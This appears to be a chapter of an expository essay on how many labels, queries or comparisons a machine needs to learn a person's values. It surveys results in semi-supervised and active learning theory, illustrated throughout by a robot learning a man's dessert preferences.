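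These results depend on the robot having the right model of the evaluator's beliefs, and her feedback alone can't show whether it does. Her approval of the hovering hand fits equally well whether she thinks she sees a grasp and likes grasping, or sees the hand hovering and likes that. The belief model is part of her decision rule, so a robot that tried to learn it from the same feedback would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

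Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features she cares about, so they prove that a less exact model is enough. The model must be complete, and it must be able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. Roughly, it can use its own features if a linear map converts them into hers in a way that is consistent with what she believes about each observation. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since other researchers have found linear maps from such representations to concepts that people understand. They suggest this as a direction for experiments and do not show that any existing AI model meets the condition.

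## What unlabelled data can add

All the remedies so far need judgements that somebody can vouch for, and these are scarce, while unlabelled data is nearly free. Semi-supervised learning tries to learn a rule from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. (The occasional careful evaluations that Everitt and colleagues considered are a version of it for reinforcement learning.)

### Two clusters and a boundary

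Suppose the shop sells 1,000 desserts and the robot knows how much sugar each contains. Half are light, spread evenly between 5 and 15 grams, and half are rich, spread evenly between 35 and 45 grams. The man likes every dessert up to some amount of sugar and none above it, and the robot has to find his limit.

If the limit is 25 grams, it falls in the empty space between the clusters. A robot that assumes he likes all of a cluster or none of it needs one label from each, and then judges the other 998 desserts correctly. If the limit is 40 grams, it runs through the middle of the rich cluster, and the same robot with two labels misjudges about 250 desserts.

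The list of desserts is the same in both cases. Another million desserts would show the clusters more sharply, but would tell the robot nothing about where the limit is. In symbols, the probability of meeting a dessert $x$ with the label $y$ is

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Unlabelled data reveals $P(x)$, but the robot needs $P(y \mid x)$. It can use the first to infer the second only if it has a reason from outside the unlabelled data to think they are related, such as a belief that people rarely value items in the same cluster differently.

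### The case that it hardly helps

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked how much unlabelled data can help a learner that assumes nothing about this relation. They gave the learner the exact distribution of the data, as if it had seen infinitely many unlabelled examples, and counted the labels it needs to get its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

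A rule like the man's sugar limit is called a threshold. If some threshold gets every label right, a learner with labels alone needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ of them. A learner that also knows the distribution needs at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln 2}{2\varepsilon},$$

provided the distribution is continuous, so that no single amount of sugar has a positive probability. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, that is 461 labels without the distribution and 265 with it.

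The saving comes from where the robot places its guess. Without knowing the distribution, it sets the limit at the sweetest dessert it knows he likes, and it fails if none of its labelled desserts is among the 1% of desserts just below his true limit. If it knows the distribution, it can set the limit at the median of the desserts between the sweetest he is known to like and the least sweet he is known to dislike. That guess can be off by more than 1% only if more than 2% of all desserts lie in that gap. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that for small $\varepsilon$ no learner can do much better, so knowing the distribution saves at most a factor of about two.

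Clusters don't increase the saving. We can stretch the sugar scale where desserts are crowded and squeeze it where they are sparse until they are evenly spread. Any sugar limit is still a limit on the new scale, so the hardest limit to find is exactly as hard to find among clustered desserts as among evenly spread ones.

Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar result for cases where no rule in the class is perfect. For thresholds and rules made up of at most $d$ intervals, again with continuous distributions, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. They conjectured that the same holds for every hypothesis class. Each class would have a constant $c$ and a learner using only labelled examples that, once $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small enough, never needs more than $c$ times as many labels as the best learner that knows the distribution.

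They also show that clusters can mislead a learner even when each label has its own cluster. Suppose the disliked desserts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the liked ones an equally wide curve centred on 2. Together they form a single hump that peaks at 1. The best boundary is also at 1, so an algorithm that looks for a sparse region will avoid it. If the second curve is wider and centred on 4, there is a dip between the two, but a boundary at the bottom of the dip misclassifies about 21% of examples, compared with 17% for the best boundary.

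### Assuming a relation

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, made the relation an explicit assumption. Their learner starts with a hypothesis class and a compatibility function $\chi$, which gives each pair of a rule $h$ and an example $x$ a number from 0 to 1. The compatibility of a rule with the data distribution $D$ is the average

$$\chi(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\chi(h, x)].$$

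No label appears in this formula, so the learner can estimate compatibility from unlabelled data. In the shop, $\chi$ might be 0 for any dessert within 5 grams of the limit and 1 for the rest. A limit of 25 grams then has a compatibility of 1, and a limit of 40 grams has only 0.5, because every rich dessert is within 5 grams of it.

The learner can discard the incompatible rules and use its labels to choose among the others. By a standard bound, if one of $N$ rules is right, $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough for any learner that picks a rule consistent with them. With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, 369 labels are enough for a million rules, and 139 are enough if the unlabelled data cuts the list to ten.

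This works only if the right rule is compatible and the data makes many of the wrong ones incompatible. If the desserts were spread evenly over the whole scale, nearly every limit would have the same compatibility and the robot would need just as many labels. If the right rule is incompatible, the robot discards it at the start. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner confined to compatible rules can have an error of at least $\varepsilon$, however many labels it gets, unless every rule in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of a compatible one. They also object that the approach provides no way to check whether the assumption holds.

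Under strong enough assumptions, a learner needs only one label. If the desserts a person likes follow one bell curve and the ones they dislike follow another, a learner may be able to recover both curves from unlabelled data, and then needs one label to tell which is which. Balcan and Blum prove a result of this kind for co-training, where each example comes in two views, such as a dessert's recipe and its photograph. If a linear rule on either view alone gives the right label, and the two views are independent once the label is fixed, a fast algorithm can reach any desired accuracy from one labelled example.

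The algorithm uses too few labels to check its own result. To verify that a rule has an error below $\varepsilon$, a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. A robot with one label might have a rule that is 99% accurate, but it would need about 100 more labels to distinguish that rule from one based on a false assumption.

### How the conjecture failed

The 2008 paper *Unlabeled data* reports that theorists' attempts to characterise when unlabelled data helps had had little success, and sometimes appeared to conflict with each other and with intuition.

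*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) then gave a counterexample to the conjecture that doesn't assume clusters match labels. Each example is a list of $n$ features that are present or absent, and the label depends on just one of them. In the shop, the features could be ingredients, and the man likes a dessert if and only if it contains one particular ingredient.

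*The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) gives a simpler variant. Suppose that chocolate is in half of all desserts, every other ingredient is in 1% of them, and ingredients occur independently. A robot that has studied enough menus knows this. If chocolate decides whether the man likes a dessert, he likes about half of them. If any other ingredient decides it, he likes about 1% of them, and the robot will be right 99% of the time if it assumes that he likes nothing. A few labels are enough to distinguish these two cases, no matter how many ingredients exist.

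A robot without the menus has to pick out chocolate using only its labelled desserts. Suppose it has six, of which he likes three. The chance that a given rare ingredient is in exactly those three is about one in a million. With a million ingredients, about one will match by accident, and with a trillion, about a million will. The robot would then need about 12 labels to get back to one accidental match. The number of labels it needs grows without limit as the number of ingredients grows.

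Darnstädt and colleagues also prove upper limits on the saving. These depend on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, which is the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

| Hypothesis class | How many times more labels a learner without unlabelled data may need |
|---|---|
| finite, with $N$ rules | at most on the order of $\ln N$ |
| finite VC dimension $d$ | at most on the order of $d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
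| infinite VC dimension | no limit, for at least one such class |

All three results assume that some rule in the class is exactly right. The two upper limits also require the class to contain the rules "likes everything" and "likes nothing", and they let the learner without unlabelled data make twice as many errors. Darnstädt and colleagues say that without this allowance such limits are impossible even for simple classes. In the unlimited case, a learner with unlabelled data needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2 + \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels. For any learner without unlabelled data and any number of labels, some distribution in the family requires more than that number, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

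The conjecture therefore does not hold for every hypothesis class. A weaker version holds for finite classes, with a constant that depends on the size of the class. No single constant works for all finite classes, because Darnstädt and colleagues also give a sequence of them in which the saving from unlabelled data grows without limit.

The saving grows slowly, though. Golovnev and colleagues prove that it is on the order of $\log n$ for $n$ ingredients, which is why going from a million ingredients to a trillion only doubled the number of labels. They also prove that there is no saving for the class of all possible rules. If the man might like any set of desserts, the robot can't infer anything about one dessert from his verdict on another, and knowing how common each dessert is doesn't help.

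### With finite amounts of data

Assuming that the learner knows the unlabelled distribution perfectly ignores how much unlabelled data it would need to learn it. The number of menus the robot has to study also grows with the number of ingredients, so for any fixed number of menus, someone could design a shop where the robot fails. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, argue for a stricter comparison, in which the set of possible problems is fixed and the number of labelled examples determines how many unlabelled ones the learner gets.

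On these terms, unlabelled data can never make an unlearnable problem learnable. If a learner succeeds with 100 labelled examples and 10,000 unlabelled ones, it can also succeed with 10,100 labelled examples by ignoring 10,000 of the labels. The problem was therefore already learnable from labelled data alone, only with more labels.

Unlabelled data can still make learning much faster. Göpfert and colleagues construct a problem in which it makes the avoidable error fall in proportion to $1/\ell$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of labels. Ignoring constants, the learner then needs 100 labels instead of 10,000 to reduce that error to 1%. In another example, the error falls exponentially. They also describe earlier work on clusters separated by a gap too narrow to see unless the points are dense. With two features, 100 labelled points and a million unlabelled ones, a gap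 of about 0.01 would be visible in the unlabelled points but not the labelled ones.

*Relatively Smart II* (2026) asks whether learners that have to match certifiable error rates can achieve these savings in practice. Specifically, it asks whether unlabelled data could remove their need for extra labels entirely, and whether a learner that used unlabelled data this way would have to be much more complicated than one that simply picks a rule to fit its labels.

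### What no amount of unlabelled data can settle

The theory assumes that labels are true and that enough of them would determine the answer. Under those assumptions, unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed, which helps with the query barrier but not with identification. Identification becomes a problem again when the robot has no labels at all.

The two-world argument then applies again. Swapping "likes" and "dislikes" in any rule leaves the desserts unchanged, so the robot must be wrong about at least half of them in one of the two worlds. Compatibility doesn't help, because a boundary that avoids the clusters still avoids them after the swap.

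Armstrong concluded from his theorem with Mindermann that unsupervised learning, which has no labels, cannot deduce what people prefer, and that a machine would need at least semi-supervised learning. Records of behaviour count as unlabelled data here because they fit a reward function and its negation equally well.

He was much less sure how many labels or assumptions would be enough. People produce an enormous amount of data that a machine could use once its basic assumptions were right. But they produce it for other people, who already accept what is left unsaid, so it rarely includes explicit labels. He felt that a machine would probably need only a few assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists think.

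One of his thought experiments shows how a wrong assumption could persist despite a great deal of data. An alien anthropologist notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when calm and when upset. Her own species is sincere when speaking emotionally in public, so she assumes humans are too. When people calmly explain her mistake in private, she disregards them. When they shout the explanation in public instead, she notices that it sounds forced and concludes that calm opinions are insincere even when shouted, so the correction makes her theory worse.

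One reader replied that any machine would need some examples labelled good or bad anyway, and that these would presumably settle which statements to trust. Another disputed the premise that calm private remarks are closer to a person's values, saying this wasn't true of him or of many people he knew. The robot in the kitchen was going to trust whatever the man says before breakfast. His reply is a problem for anyone who hopes a few labels will be enough, because people evidently disagree about which of their remarks should be trusted in this way.

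### Inferring values from other values

Even if a robot's labels are true, they will cover only a tiny part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For instance, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it. He argues that statistics about other people work well for recommending music, but not for highly personal situations or for new technologies and catastrophes that nobody has experienced.

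His answer is that values depend on each other. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something else they want, so an observer who knows a few basic values and how the world works can infer others. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and the impact terms measure how it changes a person's prospects for other outcomes $x_i$. Suppose a man gives falling ill a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0, and he believes that nightly cake raises his risk of illness from 20% to 30%. The impact of the cake is then $-3 - (-2) = -1$.

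This is the kind of assumption Balcan and Blum had in mind, because it relates values to facts that a robot can learn without labels. The robot could use medical texts to estimate the risk well. With one label for how much the man minds being ill, it could then infer his attitude to thousands of foods, medicines and habits, including ones he has never heard of.

It would still lack the terms $r(o)$. Whether cake is better for him than fruit depends on whether his enjoyment of it outweighs the 1 point of health he loses, and no medical text records how much he enjoys it. De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers have overestimated how irreducibly complex human values are. He is surely right that nobody needs a separate label for scorpions. How many labels are still needed depends on how many things people value for their own sake, which he doesn't estimate. He also leaves open what a machine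 should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

### Language models

Developers train a language model in two stages that resemble semi-supervised learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of human judgements. Nearly all the text is unlabelled with respect to any one user's values, though it is full of other people's opinions.

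Pretraining can teach a model which situations are alike, so that it can apply a judgement about one to the others. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied how much it matters that a model judges similarity as people do. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment, and measure it by the correlation between the similarities that a person and a model assign to the same pairs of actions.

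In a simple case with two judged actions and one new one, they derive the learner's prediction for the new action as

$$\hat y = \frac{c_g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}.$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the known scores, $c_g$ is how similar the new action is to each of the judged ones, $c_p$ is how similar those two are to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Suppose a robot has taken a child's sweets and a neighbour's newspaper, and its owner scored these −1 and −2. Let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c_p = 0.5$. If the robot rates stealing a bicycle as quite similar to both, with $c_g = 0.7$, it predicts a score of −1.4, which is a good reason not to do it. If its similarity judgments are less like a human's and $c_g$ is only 0.1, it predicts −0.2. Wynn and colleagues show that, under their simplifying assumptions, errors about how new actions resemble old ones do more damage than equal errors about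 how the old ones resemble each other.

The researchers tested the idea on 50 actions described in text. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a noisy version of its human score. The learner's similarity judgements were fixed, so it could learn only how to map them to scores. The researchers took these judgements from people and from several language models, and repeated the test for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Learners with more human-like similarity judgements learned faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on new actions. AI companies have since replaced those language models, so the result is better evidence for the general mechanism than for how today's models behave.

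Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient, and one of their simulations shows why. They computed the similarities between actions from the moral scores that the learner had to discover, so by construction the boundary ran between the clusters. They then corrupted some of the similarities by replacing the underlying scores with random numbers, which is like moving the boundary into a cluster. Even perfect similarities don't reveal which end of the scale is good, because reversing every score leaves the similarities unchanged. The learner gets that information from the owner's feedback.

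With few labels, a model also has to predict the outcome of every comparison the labels don't cover. Those predictions come from pretraining and the fine-tuning method, not from the people who supplied the labels. A reward model, which learns to score answers as people would, can therefore pick up preferences from its pretraining text that nobody chose to give it. Likewise, in the formula above, if $c_g$ is 0, the learner's prediction stays at its starting value of 0 whatever the owner has told it.

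### Predicting what people say

A model that has read enough text may predict very well what the man will say at dinner, and may also predict what his sister would say about him and what a doctor would advise. It could do all this without knowing his values. Shah and colleagues found that their best predictor of behaviour inferred rewards that were almost useless.

Suppose pretraining has made two rules equally easy for the robot to learn: "buy what he says he wants" and "buy what is best by his own values". If they agree on 95 purchases in 100, the robot would need labels on 59 random purchases to have a 95% chance of including even one where they disagree. That label would also have to be correct. If the designers collect their labels at dinner parties, then whenever the rules disagree, the label will favour the rule about what he says, and a robot that follows this rule will get a perfect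 score on any test the designers make from the same labels.

More text makes the robot better at following either rule, but doesn't help it choose between them. For that, someone in a position to know the answer must provide evidence from cases where the rules disagree.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Researchers also hope that pretraining can make up for bad labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a model learns from a less capable supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. The dessert clusters show when to expect this.

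Suppose the man likes all the light desserts and none of the rich ones, and a supervisor who labels desserts on his behalf gets 20% of them wrong at random. A student that assumes all desserts in a cluster have the same label uses the majority label for each cluster. With 25 labels per cluster, it gets both clusters right more than 999 times in 1,000. When it does, it labels every dessert correctly, unlike the supervisor.

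Now suppose the supervisor mislabels the same number of desserts, but they are all rich cakes with glossy icing. She marks all 200 of these cakes as ones he likes. A student that can't detect icing will treat her mistakes as noise, and the majority of labels in the rich cluster will still lead it to the right answer. One that can detect icing may learn the rule "he likes light desserts and glossy cakes", which fits her labels perfectly, and repeat all her mistakes.

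A better representation of the world doesn't always help a student correct its supervisor. It helps if the supervisor's errors are harder to represent than the truth, as random errors are. But people's systematic mistakes appear throughout the text they write, and a model that has learned to predict that text can probably represent many of those mistakes as easily as it can represent people's values.

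## How many questions an active learner needs

A robot can also learn from fewer labels by choosing which ones to ask for. Suppose again that the man likes every dessert up to some amount of sugar and none above it, and that he answers truthfully. The robot sorts the menu by sugar and asks about the dessert in the middle. If he likes it, his limit lies in the sweeter half. Otherwise, it lies in the less sweet half. The robot then asks about the middle dessert in that half, and so on. After seven questions, it has narrowed the limit to 1/128 of the menu, so it misjudges fewer than 1% of the desserts wherever in that range it guesses the limit to be.

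A passive learner, which gets labels for desserts picked at random, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, or about 100 here. The active learner needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) calls this the canonical example of an exponential improvement. For an error of one in a million, the active learner needs about 20 questions instead of about a million labels.

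### Preferences that have to be found first

Now suppose that the man likes only desserts within a range of sweetness, which may be narrow or empty. Halving no longer works at the start, because if he dislikes the dessert in the middle, the robot can't tell which side of it his range is on.

The robot can instead ask about random desserts until it finds one he likes, and then use halving to find the two ends of the range. Finding the first dessert he likes takes ten questions on average if he likes 10% of the menu, and 1,000 if he likes 0.1%.

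The robot cannot avoid asking this many questions by choosing desserts more cleverly, because it gains nothing from adapting its questions as long as the man keeps saying no. If we divide the menu into 50 slices of 2% each, at least one slice is still untested after 49 noes. He may like exactly that slice or nothing at all, and no guess has an error below 1% in both cases. The robot therefore needs at least 50 questions to guarantee an error below 1%, and at least 500 to guarantee one below 0.1%.

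*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the star number. This is the size of the largest set of examples for which some rule in the class has, for each example, a rival that disagrees with it on that example and on none of the others. In effect, it counts the examples a learner might have to check one by one. For a single sugar limit, the star number is 2, because only the two desserts nearest the limit, one on each side, can change label without another dessert changing too. For ranges it is infinite, because a man who likes nothing has a rival who likes only dessert 1, another who likes only dessert 2, and so on.

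A learner faces the same search when a rule combines several features. Suppose the answer is yes whenever the weighted sum of an example's features passes a limit, and the rarer answer applies to a fraction $p$ of cases. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that a learner with noisy labels can't avoid a search on the order of $\min(1/p, 1/\varepsilon)$ questions. With perfect labels, it could avoid the search by asking about extreme cases, such as a dessert with a kilogram of sugar. But people so rarely meet such desserts that every answer about them could be wrong even if the overall error rate were tiny.

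A rare but strong objection poses the same problem as a narrow range. If the man is happy with 999 desserts in 1,000 but the other one would make him seriously ill, a robot that asks about random desserts will need about 1,000 questions to find it.

### Any question with a yes-or-no answer

The robot could just ask whether there is anything he must not eat. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) works out the most that a learner can gain by asking questions. The learner may ask any yes-or-no question about the unknown rule, and may choose each question based on earlier answers.

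Their bound uses the cover number $N(\varepsilon)$. This is the smallest number of rules such that every rule in the class differs from at least one of them on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A deterministic learner needs exactly

$$\lceil \log_2 N(\varepsilon) \rceil$$

questions in the worst case. That many are enough, because the robot can list the $N(\varepsilon)$ rules and halve the list with each question. Fewer can't be enough, because $k$ yes-or-no answers have only $2^k$ possible combinations, so the robot can arrive at only $2^k$ different guesses. If $2^k$ is smaller than $N(\varepsilon)$, those guesses don't cover the class, and for some rule every guess is too far off.

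If the robot may choose at random and fail with probability $\delta$, it still needs at least $\log_2[(1-\delta)N(2\varepsilon)]$ questions. Allowing it to fail half the time lowers this bound by only one question.

At an error of 1%, about 50 sugar limits are enough to approximate every possible limit, so the robot needs only six questions if it places its final guess in the middle of the remaining stretch. About 2,500 ranges are enough to approximate every possible range, so it needs only 12 questions, whereas it could need 50 or more if it asked about single desserts. The trouble with narrow ranges therefore comes from restricting the robot to questions about single desserts. But the man has to be able to answer the broader questions. He may know whether he likes anything with less than 25 grams of sugar, but he couldn't say whether his tastes match one of 1,250 rules on a list.

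Free choice of questions helps much less when the class has no structure. Suppose the man may like any subset of 300 foods, and the robot may be wrong about three of them. A counting argument shows that the robot needs at least 278 questions, because each guess differs in at most three foods from only about 4.5 million of the $2^{300}$ possible patterns. It could instead ask about 297 foods one at a time and guess the last three, so better questions would save at most 19.

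Kulkarni and colleagues also found that active questions do not make more classes learnable if the learner knows how common each case is. A class is learnable from yes-or-no questions under a given distribution if and only if $N(\varepsilon)$ is finite for every $\varepsilon$, which was already known to be the condition for passive learning.

The result is worse for a robot that doesn't know which desserts the man will meet and must be accurate whatever they are. If it can ask only yes-or-no questions, it can learn only finite classes, even if some of the questions are about the menu. After 20 questions it may know his limit to within a ten-thousandth of a gram, but all the desserts he meets could fall within that range. A passive learner doesn't have this problem, because its random examples come from the desserts he actually meets.

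Telling the robot the distribution removes the handicap. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that it can then learn exactly the classes with finite VC dimension, with a limit on the number of questions that holds for every distribution. A passive learner can already learn those classes, so knowing the distribution and being free to ask any yes-or-no question, even together, reduce the number of answers needed but do not make more classes learnable.

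### The price of noisy answers

People's answers rarely fit any simple rule perfectly. In what theorists call the agnostic or non-realisable case, even the best rule in the class disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, and the learner has to find a rule whose error is at most $\eta + \varepsilon$. Price and Zhou cite a lower bound, first proved by Matti Kääriäinen in 2006, on the number of questions any active learner needs. It is on the order of

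$$d\,\frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension.

An example shows where the squares come from. Suppose tarts make up 20% of the menu, and the robot already knows the man's verdict on everything else. He likes either 52.5% or 47.5% of the tarts, with no pattern that the robot's rules can express, so the robot can only treat all tarts as liked or all as disliked. The best rule has an error of 9.5%, and the wrong choice adds 1 percentage point.

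An active robot needs about 1,080 answers about tarts to be 95% sure of deciding correctly. A passive one needs about 5,400 labels, because only one in five random desserts is a tart. Both numbers quadruple if the robot must avoid an extra error of half a point, with verdicts correspondingly closer to even.

In general, detecting such a lean takes on the order of $(\eta/\varepsilon)^2$ answers from the noisy region, and $d$ separate regions require $d$ times as many. An active learner can ask about the noisy region directly. A passive learner has to wait for examples from it, which make up a share of about $2\eta$, so it needs on the order of $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total. Binary search loses its exponential advantage here because the robot has to repeat a question many times even when it knows exactly what to ask.

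Noisy answers are less of a problem when the robot knows the form of the noise. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) studies answers whose probabilities follow a logistic curve, as they do in the Boltzmann model when a person chooses between two options. In one example, active learners need exponentially fewer answers than passive ones.

### Being right without knowing it

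According to Hanneke and Yang, Sanjoy Dasgupta found in 2005 that even without noise, active learning is essentially no better than passive learning in the worst case for classes such as ranges. Theorists had reason for pessimism because most classes of interest seemed to behave the same way.

In 2008, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, pointed out that the pessimistic results combined two tasks. They required a learner to find an accurate rule and also to prove that the rule was accurate. Let $h_t$ be the rule that a learner proposes after $t$ questions, and $\hat\varepsilon_t$ its own upper limit on the error of that rule. The usual definition of success requires, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

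$$\mathrm{er}(h_t) \le \hat\varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon.$$

Balcan and colleagues drop the middle term and require only $\mathrm{er}(h_t) \le \varepsilon$.

For ranges, this makes a large difference. Let the robot assume that the man likes nothing until it finds a dessert he likes. For an error of 0.1%, it then needs roughly the following numbers of questions:

| Share of the menu he likes | To be accurate | To be accurate and know it |
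|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 120 | 120 |
| nothing | 0 | at least 500 |

In the last row, the robot is already correct before it asks anything. It needs the 500 questions only to rule out a narrow range that it might have missed.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a similar gain is almost always available. Take any class with finite VC dimension, any distribution of examples and any passive learner. If the passive learner needs $S_p(\varepsilon)$ labels, some active learner needs a number $S_a(\varepsilon)$ with

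$$\frac{S_a(\varepsilon)}{S_p(\varepsilon/4)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0$$

for every true rule, apart from trivial ones that the passive learner gets exactly right after finitely many labels. For many natural classes, including ranges, the improvement is exponential. They also found exceptions, but had to build somewhat contrived distributions to get them.

One technique is to split a hard class into easy parts. A man who likes some range is easy to learn about, with the number of questions depending on the width of the range, and a man who likes nothing is even easier. The robot can run a separate learner for each part and then compare the learners' proposals.

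This theorem is consistent with the lower bound of 500 questions. The lower bound applies to the worst man for a given accuracy. Balcan and colleagues instead fix the man and then let the required error shrink towards zero, so a search of 1,000 questions counts as a constant. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024) notes that most guarantees in the field are worst-case.

The missing proof can matter a great deal for a robot that has to act on what it learns. Suppose it has asked about 100 random desserts and the man could eat all of them safely. If one dessert in 1,000 would make him seriously ill, the robot had a 90% chance of not asking about any harmful ones. Its rule "everything is safe" is 99.9% accurate, which is good by the theorem's standard. But that standard counts every misjudged dessert equally, and the robot has no way to know whether it has asked enough questions to start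 buying desserts.

### Improving on passive learners

The proof by Balcan and colleagues used a method that had to be designed for a particular distribution of examples. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) removed this restriction with a procedure that turns any passive learner for a class with finite VC dimension into an active one. The active learner needs fewer labels, asymptotically, for every distribution and every nontrivial true rule. The procedure assumes that the labels contain no noise. For noisy labels, Hanneke improved on the known guarantees for passive learning under broad conditions, but he also proved that an equally general conversion is impossible.

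Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that active learning helps every class when labels are noisy, which had been an open question. The leading term in the optimal number of questions is always smaller than the number of labels a passive learner needs, by a factor proportional to $\eta$. Multiplying the passive learner's $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$ labels by $\eta$ gives $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$, the same order as Kääriäinen's bound. Earlier general guarantees contained an extra factor that could cancel the gain for some classes.

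The negative result of 2012 and the positive one of 2025 are compatible because they make different comparisons. The 2012 procedure starts from a particular passive learner and has to beat it in every nontrivial case, including noisy cases to which that learner may be unusually well suited. The 2025 theorem compares the best worst-case guarantee available to active learners with the best one available to passive learners. An active method can have the better guarantee without beating every passive learner in the cases that suit that learner best.

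The word "always" in the title also applies only to the leading term, which dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\eta$. The cost of searching for a rare preference comes on top. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with $d = 1$, the orders of magnitude are:

| Error of the best rule, $\eta$ | Extra error allowed, $\varepsilon$ | Passive, $\eta/\varepsilon^2$ | Active, $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Possible search, $1/\varepsilon$ |
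|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Active learning needs about a tenth as many labels as passive learning in the middle row, but in the bottom row the search alone may take as many labels as passive learning.

In the agnostic case, theorists measure error against the labels themselves, so a robot that learned only to predict what the man says would count as a success.

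### One bit per comparison

Researchers often learn about values by asking people which of two things they prefer. If people must pick one of the two, each answer contains at most one bit, so the counting argument of Kulkarni and colleagues applies. To rank 300 foods, a robot has to distinguish $300!$ possible orders, which takes at least 2,042 comparisons however well it chooses them. That is far fewer than the 44,850 possible pairs.

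Noise reduces how much the robot learns from each answer. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a person who errs at random is equivalent to a noisy communication channel, which has a calculable capacity. An answer that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries only about 0.03. At 60% accuracy, the robot needs at least 34 answers to learn as much as it would from one reliable answer.

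Structure in the reward reduces the number of questions again. Suppose the man's reward is a weighted sum of five features, and the robot must estimate the weights to within a tenth of their maximum overall size. Each such estimate covers at most $1/10^5$ of the possible weights, so the robot needs at least 17 comparisons. For ten features, it needs at least 34. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of features, and the robot never has to ask about most of the foods those features describe.

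An active learner also needs fewer questions when each answer carries more information. Amin and Singh's 25 experiments were enough to place 300 foods, which takes about 1,700 bits, because each experiment was equivalent to hundreds of comparisons.

### Agreement among many people

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, derives a much larger cost for groups. His model has $N$ agents, who may be people or machines, and $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different information and different prior beliefs, and exchange messages until each pair of them expects nearly the same score on each objective:

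$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\,\big) > 1 - \delta \quad \text{for all } i, k, j.$$

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and prior beliefs, any way of exchanging messages needs on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. With 1,000 people, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, and ignoring the constant, that is about 660 million bits. The bound holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people will have to agree on a short list of objectives instead.

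The theorem itself is about cost, and Nayebi proves that agreement is always possible in his model. He gives a method whose number of messages is at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where $D$ is the largest number of states for any objective. The number of states may be a more serious obstacle than the number of objectives. For a class of methods in which each bit changes the odds by only a limited factor, and the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way, he raises the lower bound to

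$$M N^2\,[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)].$$

Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and $D$ is now the smallest number of states for any objective. With a million states, $\nu = 0.1$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1%, $D\nu$ is 100,000, while $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is less than 7.

The factor $M$ applies only if each objective needs its own agreement. Nayebi's proof requires only that some set of objectives needs this much communication, and real objectives may overlap. Suppose all 100 objectives are weighted averages of five basic ones, such as health and enjoyment, and everyone knows the weights. If two people's expectations differ by at most 1% on each of the five, they differ by at most 1% on any weighted average of them. The group then has to agree on five objectives instead of 100, and the 660 million bits fall to 33 million. De Font-Reaulx argues that people want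 most things for the sake of a few others, which suggests that human values have at least some of this structure.

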